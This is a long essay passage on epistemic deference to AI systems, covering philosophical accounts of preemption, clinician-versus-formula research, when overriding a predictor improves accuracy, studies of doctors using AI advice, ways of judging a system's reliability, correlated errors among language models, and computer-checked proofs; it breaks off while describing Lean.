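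Hexsel replies that what the expert *believes* replaces a layperson's reasons, and the patient hasn't learned what the doctor believes because he is lying. If his misconduct had already begun when he gave this assurance, she had good reason to doubt that he believed it. Preemption then doesn't apply, so it rules out none of her reasons. The reply works in that situation. It also shows that a patient has to keep judging an authority's honesty while she defers to his knowledge, and the same reasons can bear on both his honesty and his medical claims. For example, she may suspect that a doctor is lying partly because the examination doesn't fit what she knows about medicine.

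### Lange on deference to AI systems

Most of the preemption debate has been about people, but a few philosophers, including Lange (2025) in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, have extended it to AI systems. Lange accepts that some of these systems are authorities, and he calls the view that their outputs should replace a user's own reasons "AI preemptionism". He thinks the track-record argument makes this view tempting, because a system with a narrow task doesn't get tired and can improve much faster than a person. But he argues that three familiar objections to preemption are more serious when the authority is a machine.

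The first is that deference becomes uncritical. Human authorities and AI systems both overlook things, but Lange thinks a system with an excellent record and hidden reasoning will seem infallible. Its users may then assume it has already considered whatever they know. The patient who got 86% from a chatbot because he hadn't mentioned his trait could easily make this mistake.

The second is that people can get stuck with bad authorities. Lackey argues that someone who grows up among extremists will choose extremists as authorities, and that preemption then leaves him no way to correct his beliefs. Jäger points out that extremists don't qualify if an authority must really be better placed than the layperson, but he admits this won't help the person who has chosen them. Lange thinks AI systems can make the problem worse by shaping what users read without their noticing. He also says these systems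 don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that can warn us when a human expert is out of her depth. Chatbots do often express doubt, but they may not always do so in the right places.

Lange's third objection is that users give up their reasons and get none in return. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with a program's unexplained diagnosis no longer has any idea why the diagnosis might be right. The objection applies less to a language model that gives an argument for its answer, provided the doctor can check the argument.

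The first two objections are largely about how people are likely to behave. They are good reasons not to teach people to defer without question, but they don't show that a user's own reasons keep their weight once he has the output of a better judge. Lange could have added a difficulty specific to machines. Hexsel answered the case of the predatory doctor by distinguishing what an expert says from what he believes. AI preemptionism applies directly to outputs, so if a company has trained a system to recommend the company's products, the user can't refuse to defer on the ground that the system doesn't believe what it tells him.

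Lange instead proposes a total evidence view, on which the system's output adds to the user's reasons rather than replacing them. Under his rule, the user defers unless there is one of four grounds for withholding or reconsidering deference. Lange hopes that having to watch for these grounds will help people keep their skills, which he sees as a reason for human oversight that doesn't depend on moral or political values. He thinks few current systems qualify as authorities, though some closely tested programs for reading medical images come close.

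Each of the four grounds has a close counterpart in the limited preemption of Constantin and Grundmann:

| Lange's ground for withholding deference | Counterpart in Grundmann's account |
|---|---|
| The question lies outside the field in which the system has been validated | A verdict has authority only within the expert's field |
| Evidence suggests systematic bias or recurring errors | Evidence from outside the field can discredit an expert |
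| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | Laypeople can use what other experts think |
| The user has reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider | A verdict doesn't replace reasons the expert hasn't considered |

When none of the four grounds for withholding deference applies, Lange's rule and preemption seem to have the same result. Suppose a program reads scans exactly as well as the specialist and reports "absent", while the patient reads "present". Under Lange's rule the patient defers, which presumably puts him at 14%, the same as under preemption. Under the total evidence view, as Lange defines it, he should combine the output with his own reading and arrive at 19%. Lange could count the patient's reading as something the program didn't consider, but then almost every user would have a ground for withholding deference, and the rule would rarely require deference. So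 as a rule for single verdicts, Lange's alternative is very close to defeasible preemption.

The two accounts differ more over how a user may discover that a system is unreliable. Suppose Nora's hospital uses a program that classifies heart tracings correctly 95% of the time, while Nora gets 70% right and makes her mistakes independently. She should expect to disagree with it on about 32 of every 100 tracings, and the program will be right in most of those cases. If its accuracy fell to 60%, perhaps because the hospital had bought new equipment, she would disagree with it on about 46. On a strict interpretation of Grundmann's account, she can't count these disagreements against the program, because they come from her own reading of the tracings. She would have to wait for a cardiologist's opinion or later tests. Lange sets no such limit on what can count as evidence of recurring errors. Nora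 could therefore defer on every tracing and still record how often she disagrees, and a rise like this one would give her reason to have the program checked.

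## When overriding a better predictor helps

Nora's hospital could let her overrule its program whenever she thinks it has misread a tracing, instead of only recording her disagreements. Doctors faced similar choices long before AI, first between a senior colleague's opinion and published research, and later between their own judgment and a statistical formula.

### Medicine's attempt to put evidence above experts

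*Evidence-Based Medicine*, a 1992 manifesto by a group of doctors called the Evidence-Based Medicine Working Group, opens with a junior doctor whose patient, a 43-year-old man, has just had his first seizure and wants to know whether he will have another. In "the way of the past", a senior colleague tells her that the risk is high but can't give a number, and she tells the patient this. In "the way of the future", she searches a database, finds 25 articles, and picks one that meets the standards for a good study of prognosis. She learns that the risk of another seizure within a year is between 43% and 51%, and that it will probably drop below 20% if he goes 18 months without one. The search takes half an hour and costs $2.68.

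The group wrote that the new approach "puts a much lower value on authority", because doctors can learn to assess research themselves and so judge what experts tell them. They still wanted junior doctors to learn from experienced colleagues how to examine a patient, and they accepted that many parts of clinical practice will never be properly tested. The hierarchies of evidence that became standard in the movement usually put randomised trials and reviews of them near the top and expert opinion at the bottom.

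Few doctors can spend half an hour in a database on every question. Even the manifesto supported journals that summarise the best new studies, and guidelines based on careful reviews. Wieten, in a history of the movement, describes how its manuals shifted from teaching doctors to appraise studies to giving them "pre-evaluated evidence". Critics conclude that authority has simply passed from senior doctors to the people who grade and summarise research. Upshur, in *Making the Grade*, examines one such body, the GRADE Working Group, which sets standards for interpreting evidence, and finds reasons to remain dissatisfied with evidence-based medicine. Goldenberg's *Iconoclast or Creed?* blames the rigid hierarchy of evidence.

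The critics are right that a doctor who follows a guideline without reading the studies is deferring to the panel that wrote it. But if the panel lists its studies and grading rules, other experts can check its judgment, which they could not do with the senior colleague's "high".

Another worry was that evidence-based medicine would lead doctors to follow guidelines mechanically. *Evidence based medicine: what it is and what it isn't* answers that it isn't "cookbook" medicine, because the doctor combines the best research with her own expertise and the patient's choices. That leaves open what she should do when her expertise and the research disagree.

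### Clinicians and formulas

Psychologists have studied a version of this conflict since the 1920s. In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl (1996) reply to clinicians who say they use both judgment and statistics. If a formula predicts an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts he will do badly, the school can't both admit and reject him, so it has to know which method is right more often.

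In a 1943 study, counsellors and an equation each predicted the grades of first-year college students. The equation used only an aptitude test and high school grades. The counsellors had both, along with personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, once later critics had corrected the score of one study. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 studies of predictions about health or human behaviour, from medical diagnoses to parole violations. In each study, both methods made predictions about the same people, and the formula used no information that the clinicians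 lacked. The researchers counted one method as better only if the difference was at least about as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. By this standard, the formula did better in 64 studies, the clinicians did better in 8, and the two were roughly equal in 64.

In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more. Their training and experience made little difference to how well they did compared with the formula. The eight studies in which the clinicians predicted better have nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute those results to chance and the clinicians' extra information. They admit that someone who favours clinical judgment could instead take the eight studies as evidence that it works better in a few areas.

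In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout draw a "Golden Rule" from the results: when formulas and human experts make social predictions from the same evidence, the formulas are at least as reliable, and typically more so. But most of this research compares a clinician's own predictions with a formula's. A clinician who sees the formula's prediction and changes it only occasionally might still do better than the formula alone.

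### The broken leg

Meehl himself described a case in which someone should override a formula. Suppose the formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula, because it doesn't account for the broken leg and the effect of the injury is obvious.

Every case includes something the formula leaves out, but such a detail matters to a prediction only if it changes the odds, and whether to override depends on how much it changes them. Clinicians often object that percentages don't apply to a unique person. Grove and Meehl answer with a prisoner whose captor forces him to play Russian roulette once. He can choose a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers or a revolver with five. He should obviously choose the first, even though he will never repeat the choice.

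The formula's 90% means odds of 9 to 1 that the professor will go. Among nights with the same formula inputs, a new fact must be more than nine times as likely when he stays at home as when he goes out to reverse the prediction. A broken leg easily passes this test. But suppose he yawned at lunch, which he does twice as often on days when he stays at home. The odds fall only to 9 to 2, so he is still 82% likely to go.

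In the scan example, the odds of illness given the specialist's report are about 6 to 1, so the trait that is ten times as common among healthy people also passes the test.

### The condition for overriding

A user who regularly overrides a system can check whether her overrides improve her accuracy overall. On yes-or-no questions, each override either corrects a wrong answer or replaces a right one with a wrong one, so overriding helps only if more than half of the answers she rejects are wrong.

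Suppose a system is right on 85 of 100 cases, and a user responds to its answers like this:

| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 75 | 7 | 82 |
| User rejects | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

She ends up right on 75 + 8 = 83 cases, two fewer than if she had accepted every answer. She can tell right answers from wrong ones to some degree, since she rejects 53% of the wrong answers and only 12% of the right ones. But there are so many more right answers that she still rejects more right answers than wrong ones.

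In general, if the system is right with frequency *a*, and the user rejects a share *w* of its wrong answers and a share *r* of its right ones, she gains

(1 − a)w − ar

This is positive only if

w / r > a / (1 − a)

In the example, *w* / *r* is about 4.5, but the system's accuracy requires more than 5.7. If her rejection rates stayed the same with other systems, she would get these results:

| System's accuracy alone | *w* / *r* must exceed | Accuracy with her overrides |
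|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.3 | 78% |
| 85% | 5.7 | 83% |
| 95% | 19 | 86% |

A habit of overriding that helped with an old system can therefore do harm with a better one, even though the user is as perceptive as before.

The condition is stricter when there are more than two possible answers, because she must also find the right replacement. Suppose she rejects 20 diagnoses, 12 of them wrong, and replaces only 6 of those 12 correctly. She gains 6 right answers but loses the 8 that were already right.

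The count also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If missing a disease is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test, a doctor may reasonably order the test even though the program is probably correct that the disease is absent.

The user's doubts can be useful even when her overrides don't help. In the first table, 44% of the answers she rejects are wrong, compared with 9% of those she accepts. If she sends the 18 doubtful cases to a specialist who gets 95% of them right, the final score rises to about 92. She therefore has good reason to ask for a second opinion on these cases, but not to substitute her own answers.

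### How people do with AI advice

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the system's output and made the final decision.

People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The results varied a great deal, and much of the variation depended on whether the people or the system did better alone. The combination beat the people alone by 0.46 when they were better than the system, but fell 0.54 short of the system when the system was better.

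In one experiment, overriding the AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%, so more than half of the AI answers that people rejected must have been right. In classifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the two together 90%. To gain 17 points over the AI, people must have corrected at least 17 of every 27 mistakes it made. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust themselves.

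Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average, but the type of task did. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 when people chose between fixed options and gained 0.19 when people created something open-ended, such as a text, though the gain could be due to chance.

Most of these experiments predate current language models. Trials from 2025 and 2026 found that doctors do better with AI advice than without it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions, saw the answer and sources from a system called CORA, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers, changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, and stayed wrong 105 times.

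*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists had 2.31 times the odds of a correct diagnosis with AI assistance. For a pathologist who is right 75% of the time alone, that would mean about 87% with help. Doctors might improve on a second look at a case even without help, but the odds were 2.48 times as high with AI when the analysis included only the first round of readings, before anyone had seen a case twice. Pathologists abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one in only 0.6% of assisted readings.

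Doctors don't accept every AI suggestion. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), five junior specialists each corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses after seeing the system's suggestions, and sometimes gave up right ones. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians followed guidelines 50.5% of the time alone and 70.0% after reading AI recommendations. One of them was right to reject a recommendation to start a thyroid hormone, because the physician could name the missing step, a test to confirm the diagnosis.

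These gains match the earlier finding that people do better with AI than alone. They don't show that the doctors were right to overrule the AI as often as they did, because that depends on how well it would have done by itself. For example, the physicians would have done better to copy CORA if it would have been right on 90% of the dermatology questions, but their own judgment added a lot if it would have been right on 75%.

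In ordinary practice, it can be hard to tell which decisions were mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) found that AI advice reduced treatment errors by 12.7% when physicians rated the records, but by 21.5% when the language model GPT-4.1 did. Physicians agreed on whether a record contained any error only modestly more often than by chance.

### Acting on private evidence

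Under Lange's rule, users should withhold or reconsider deference when they have reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider. The research on formulas is a strong argument for reconsidering before withholding. Most of the clinicians in the meta-analysis had private evidence, but they rarely beat the formula with it. A user should override the system only when a fact is strong enough to reverse its odds, as the broken leg was, and she is sure the system hasn't already accounted for that fact.

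Weaker evidence is often more useful as an input to the system than as a reason for the user to override it. Grove and Meehl point out that a formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seems "withdrawn", or a clinician's rating on a scale. Each morning, a nurse could rate from 1 to 5 how much worse her patient looks than the day before. After enough patients, the hospital could work out how much weight her ratings deserve and add them to the program.

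If a doctor does override the predictor, someone should record whether she was right. Grove and Meehl suggest that a supervised clerk could tally a clinic's correct and incorrect predictions, and the same clerk could tally overrides. But if 8 of a doctor's first 18 overrides turn out right, she may be a poor judge of when to override or may just have been unlucky. To distinguish a true rate of 44% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence, the clerk would need about 320 overrides. At 18 overrides per 100 patients, that means about 1,800 patients, so a hospital may have to pool several doctors' records to find out whether their overrides help.

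## Judging reliability without following the reasoning

A clerk can count a doctor's good and bad overrides only because someone eventually finds out what was wrong with each patient. Tom has no such records for his cardiologist or his chatbot, and he can't follow their reasoning. People need experts most on the subjects where they are worst at judging what experts tell them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, traces the difficulty of judging experts back to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

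Hardwig conceded that picking out the best experts is hard. Goldman is a little more hopeful. He suggests that a novice choosing between rival experts look at their arguments, how far other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

### Goldman's five sources

Most of what an expert says to support a claim is "esoteric", meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. But the novice can still watch how a debate goes. If one expert answers every point her opponent makes and the opponent never answers hers, Goldman thinks the novice may reasonably infer that she knows more. Goldman is warier of quick, polished replies, because well-coached witnesses give them too. A chatbot's replies are quick and polished on every subject, including the ones it gets wrong, so Tom learns little from how well it argues. He is better off when an answer comes with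 something a computer can check, such as a formal proof.

Agreement among experts adds evidence for a claim only if they might have disagreed had the claim been false. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Even a thousand such followers add no evidence beyond the guru's word. If several chatbots all warn Tom against a decongestant, they may add just as little to the warning of one, depending on how alike they are.

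Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since an established authority certifies that a trainee has mastered what it regards as the basic methods and facts of the field. An AI system can pass a medical exam too, but its result is weaker evidence of competence. Someone who passes a cardiology exam has almost always learned things that the exam didn't test, such as how to notice a loose electrode. Nobody can assume this about an AI system, so its result is evidence of little beyond its ability to answer similar questions.

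To show the effect of interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An AI company that tests its own system has a similar interest in the result, and it can choose which tests to publish.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, but it is puzzling how a novice could tell whether the expert's answers were right. He answers that a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy to check later. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day can find out by looking up. Similarly, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it works after a repair.

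AI systems are easier than people to judge by track record. A hospital can test a program on thousands of old ECGs with known diagnoses, more than any cardiologist would agree to read for a test. But those results are for the version the hospital tested, and they may not apply if the company replaces it with a new one.

### When a court has to choose between experts

The best-known legal version of the novice's problem comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who asked how a jury can decide between two experts when the court called them because jurors can't judge such matters. *Embracing Deference* (Cheng, Currier and Hampton 2023) points out that the problem applies equally to judges. Under the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a judge must decide whether scientific testimony is sound enough for the jury to hear.

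Cheng (2022), in *The Consensus Rule*, would scrap this system because it asks laypeople for judgments that only experts can make. Jurors would instead decide whether the relevant expert community believes that a drug causes birth defects, not whether it does. Caudill, Collins and Evans (2024), in *Judges Should Be Discerning Consensus, Not Evaluating Scientific Expertise*, call this one of the most constructive criticisms of *Daubert*. They explain that his proposal would abolish the hearings in which judges screen experts and would require verdicts to follow the consensus. Under an older test, from 1923, courts also looked to the scientific community, but only to decide whether an expert's method was accepted widely enough to admit the testimony.

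A layperson has some chance of answering Cheng's question. A juror who can't assess a study of birth defects can still find out what most epidemiologists think. But somebody has to decide which community's view counts. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, warns that forensic scientists may certify one another and appear to agree even though nobody has rigorously tested their main assumptions. He describes an English murder trial in which a specialist in ear prints was "absolutely convinced" that the defendant's ear had left a mark on the victim's window. The judge told the jurors they could convict on this evidence alone if they were sure it was correct. Prosecutors dropped the charges after DNA from the mark turned out not to be the defendant's.

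A poll of ear-print specialists would probably not have prevented this mistake. The court needed to hear from people outside the specialty who knew how to test such a method, and it takes some knowledge of science to see that. Ward also points out that an expert may be more likely than a juror to be right without being reliable enough to support a conviction.

Tom can use Cheng's question. He can't assess the chatbot's explanation of how pseudoephedrine affects the heart, but he can look up whether cardiologists advise people with his condition to avoid it. He would have more trouble finding an expert consensus on whether the chatbot itself is reliable, because companies may replace a system before researchers finish testing it.

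### Relying on a method nobody can follow

Scientists are in a similar position with computer simulations, because they can't follow how a simulation reached its result. Durán and Formanek (2018) discuss this opacity in *Grounds for trust*. They start from the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition, which says that a process is opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result. It is "essentially" opaque if no human being could know them all. Even if a weather simulation printed out every step, there would be too many for anyone to check in a lifetime.

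Durán and Formanek argue that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, whether or not she can follow its steps. If people had to check every step first, nobody could reasonably believe most simulations. Their view, "computational reliabilism", applies to computers a version of Goldman's process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine, which makes it likely that your next cup will be good too.

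Goldman's theory doesn't require people to know that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek want researchers to have reasons for trusting the methods by which they establish reliability. They describe four sources of such reasons:

- Verification shows that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation shows that its results match measurements.
- Robustness analysis shows that models built in different ways give the same result. Their example compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represents individual people while the other models travel between populations.
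- The history of a technique shows where it has worked and where it has failed.
- Experts know how to build and use the simulation, though Durán and Formanek consider this weak evidence by itself.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning. He groups the evidence for reliability into three kinds: an algorithm's technical performance, its connection with established science, and the debates and replications through which communities accept or reject it. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds an indicator for teams of people and AI systems, which is whether the team does better than the people or the AI systems do alone.

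Durán argues that accuracy alone doesn't justify believing a system's output. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs. Roughly 1,120 showed people with no convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted by the police. The network sorted about 95% of them correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found some real pattern in the photographs. Durán denies that the network's output could justify believing that a particular person is a criminal, however accurate the network was, because it has no connection with knowledge about crime from law, psychology and social science.

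This goes too far, because if the network could sort 95% of randomly chosen strangers correctly, its output would be evidence about them, just as a thermometer reading is evidence for someone who knows nothing about heat. But the test doesn't show that it can. About 39% of the photographs in the test showed convicted or wanted people. In a population where only 1% of people are criminals, a network that was right about 95% of the criminals and 95% of everyone else would be wrong about 84% of the people it flagged. And since no theory explains why faces should matter, nobody can say whether the pattern would hold in photographs from another city.

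### Which cases the record covers

The main objection to computational reliabilism is that a system is reliable only for a class of cases, and the user has to know that her case belongs to that class. Durán himself gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the judgment of local doctors. A Danish hospital therefore couldn't rely on the American results, although Watson may not have been wrong every time it disagreed with local doctors, since medical practice differs between countries.

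Even within one country, an average can hide large differences. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs that classified faces as male or female. Accuracy was around 99% for white men but as low as 65% for the group on which the programs did worst. An overall figure would have been wrong for almost everyone, too low for some people and much too high for others.

Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. A class that contains only this patient, on this morning, is narrower still but has no record at all. His advice is sensible, but a novice may lack the expertise to tell which differences matter or whether a case is unusual. Tom can easily find out whether a program was tested on people of his age, but he would not think to ask which type of scanner the hospital used, though that can matter just as much.

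*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) lists "error-related opacity" among three problems for the theory. A user may know that a system makes mistakes in 1% of cases without knowing which ones. Varying the input is a partial remedy. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) connects a system's robustness with the idea that a belief counts as knowledge only if it couldn't easily have been false. If Tom's chatbot changes its advice when he rewords his question, he has good reason to doubt the advice, even if the chatbot's overall record is excellent.

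The objection shows that a statement of reliability is incomplete unless it describes the cases it covers in terms that users can apply. For example, "Right on 99% of adult tracings from this machine, excluding patients with pacemakers" is much more useful to a nurse than "99% accurate". The objection doesn't show that people need to understand a system's steps.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose Nora's hospital picks 300 of its program's readings at random, and a cardiologist checks them all and finds no mistakes. If the program's error rate were 1%, the probability of a clean run would be

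0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. This means that if the rate were 1% or higher, fewer than 5 in 100 hospitals running the same check would find no mistakes. In general, *n* checks without a mistake bound the error rate at roughly 3/*n*, so the hospital would need about 3,000 such checks to lower the bound to 0.1%. A single mistake among the original 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

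An error rate just under 1% may still be too high. If the hospital records 100,000 tracings a year, the program could misread almost 1,000 of them.

The bound also applies only to the mix of cases from which the hospital drew its sample. Suppose 2% of its patients have pacemakers. The 300 checks will include about 6 of them, and 6 clean checks put the bound on the error rate for these patients at 39%. The program could misread a third of all pacemaker tracings and still be wrong less than 1% of the time overall. To get the 1% bound for pacemaker patients, the hospital would have to check 300 tracings from those patients alone.

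More checks don't help if the checks are faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers long used to compare AI models. A model gets credit for a problem if its code passes the accompanying tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 138 problems that models often failed. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and a report in The Decoder, the auditors found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability.

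The faulty tests made models' scores too low, and the leaked problems made them too high. A company that used the scores to choose between two models might have picked the one that had memorized more of the answers. Even 50 recent problems from its own programmers' work could be a better guide than the benchmark's 500, if that work had never left the company and so wasn't in any model's training data.

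### Confidence that matches accuracy

A track record gives the same estimate of reliability for every answer in a class. A system that states its confidence can improve on this by giving a separate estimate for each answer, if it is well calibrated, meaning that, for example, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true.

Calibration isn't enough to make a chatbot's stated confidence useful. Suppose two chatbots are each right on 80 of 100 questions. One gives every answer 80% confidence. The other gives half its answers 95% and the other half 65%, and is right that often in each half. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps a user decide which answers to check. Its 50 lower-confidence answers include about 17 or 18 of its 20 mistakes. With the first chatbot, 50 answers picked at random would include about 10.

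Tom usually sees an explanation in words, not a percentage. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) compares models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. People generally overestimated how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the models' internal confidence, people judged the answers' accuracy better and more reliably told right answers from wrong ones.

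So a model may contain useful information about its own reliability that its users never receive. Tom could ask the chatbot for a percentage, but he shouldn't assume it is calibrated. Someone has to check such percentages against the right answers to questions like his, because calibration on trivia questions may not carry over to questions about drugs.

### When several sources agree

Asking a second source is the easiest check for a novice, and it can be very effective. Suppose Tom thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true and consults sources that each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. A single "yes" makes the odds 4 to 1 in favor of the claim. Three independent sources that all say "yes" make them 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. But if the second and third sources copy the first, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

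| How the three sources are related | Probability after three "yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Independent | 98.5% |
| Share one answer on half of all questions, independent on the rest | 86% |
| Two copy the third | 80% |

The benefit of having three sources falls quickly as they become less independent. In the middle row, where they are independent half the time, they are worth much less than the midpoint between one source and three fully independent ones.

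Goldman states the condition for a second opinion to count. If X already believes a claim, Y's agreement adds support only if

P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes it and it is false)

Y can fail this test without adopting all of X's opinions. If Y adopts only 40% of them, but is as likely to adopt the false ones as the true ones, Y's agreement is no evidence that X is right. Y can also learn of a claim from X and still pass, for example by looking for objections that X never considered. So Tom's second source can know what the first one said, as long as it can catch the first one's mistakes.

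Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined whether language models can do this for one another. They took 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and checked how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Each question had three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On average, they agreed about 60% of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

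Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies. Kim and colleagues note that a separate 2025 study by Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Both studies tested models that companies have since replaced, but they give no reason to hope that better models will make more independent mistakes.

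The 60% figure covers only part of the problem, because it also matters how often two models fail on the same question. Suppose each is right on 80% of four-option questions. If they fail independently and choose wrong answers at random, an answer they agree on is 98% likely to be right. If they both fail on 12% of the questions, instead of the 4% expected by chance, and choose the same wrong answer on 60% of those, that probability drops to 91%. Agreement is still good evidence, but 9% of the agreed answers are wrong instead of 2%.

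Shared mistakes also distort track records when one model marks another's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models because it didn't credit their correct answers to questions it got wrong itself. If the hospital had used a similar program to check its 300 tracings, a clean result would have been much weaker evidence.

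Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by up to 20 firms, each of which ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants were rejected by all 20 firms, compared with about 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, but anyone the models misjudged gained little from applying to more firms.

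A less accurate source can therefore be the better second opinion. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition, and a program that is right 90% of the time gives a positive result. The probability is now 90%. A second program that is equally accurate but always gives the same answer as the first leaves it at 90%. If Nora, who is right 70% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the program's, reads the tracing and agrees, the probability rises to about 95%.

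## Checking an AI system's proofs, code and citations

A user who can check an AI system's work doesn't need to know its track record. If a chatbot claims that 8,633 is 89 × 97, anyone can do the multiplication, and the chatbot's reliability then has no bearing on whether to believe the claim. A proof can make much harder claims checkable in the same way, but since the 1970s mathematicians and philosophers have disagreed about proofs that are partly done by machine.

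### The four-colour debate

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. If some map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. They showed that this map would have to contain at least one of more than a thousand arrangements of regions. A computer then confirmed that none of these arrangements can occur in a smallest map, because one could shrink the map at that point and still need five colours. People could follow the strategy but not the whole calculation. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026), this result started a long debate over whether a proof that no human can survey is a proof at all.

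Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the four-color theorem rests partly on experiment. Mathematicians believe the theorem because they believe, on empirical evidence, that the computer used in its proof worked properly. He imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius called Simon that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof when his work is too long to check. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, though people have good evidence that computers are reliable.

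Tyler Burge argued in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998) that a computer proof can give a priori knowledge, whose justification doesn't depend on experience. A mathematician needs her eyes to read a printout, just as she does to read a colleague's proof, but her eyesight isn't part of the case for either theorem. Burge thinks we may accept what a seemingly rational source presents as true unless we have a reason for doubt, and he extends this to computers.

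That default is hard to apply to language models. Burge treats an intelligible message as a sign of a rational source. But language models also write intelligible proofs of false claims, so their readers start with a reason to doubt them.

In *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009), Kenny Easwaran described transferability, a property that matters more for deciding whom to trust. A proof is transferable if a qualified expert becomes convinced of the theorem just by considering the steps, without relying on the author's word. Easwaran used this idea to explain why mathematicians don't accept probabilistic proofs, even when the chance of error is tiny.

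A computer can test whether a large number is prime by picking smaller numbers at random and running a quick calculation on each. A prime always passes, but a number that isn't prime passes with at most a quarter of the possible picks, so its chance of passing 20 times is less than one in a trillion. Whoever runs the test therefore has very strong evidence that a number that passes is prime. But a reader who sees only the 20 picks has to trust that the author chose them at random and didn't search for 20 that pass. Readers can make their own random picks, but then they are relying on their own experiment, not on the published proof.

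Accepting Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem falls between trusting evidence and trusting persons. Readers can repeat the calculation on their own computers, so they needn't take Appel and Haken's word for it, but they can't go through every step themselves. In 2005, Georges Gonthier removed much of the remaining doubt with a version that a proof assistant checked from start to finish.

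### What Lean checks

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean, which mathematicians now use widely, works roughly like this:

1. The author states the theorem in Lean's language. Every term needs a formal definition, which can come from a shared library called Mathlib.
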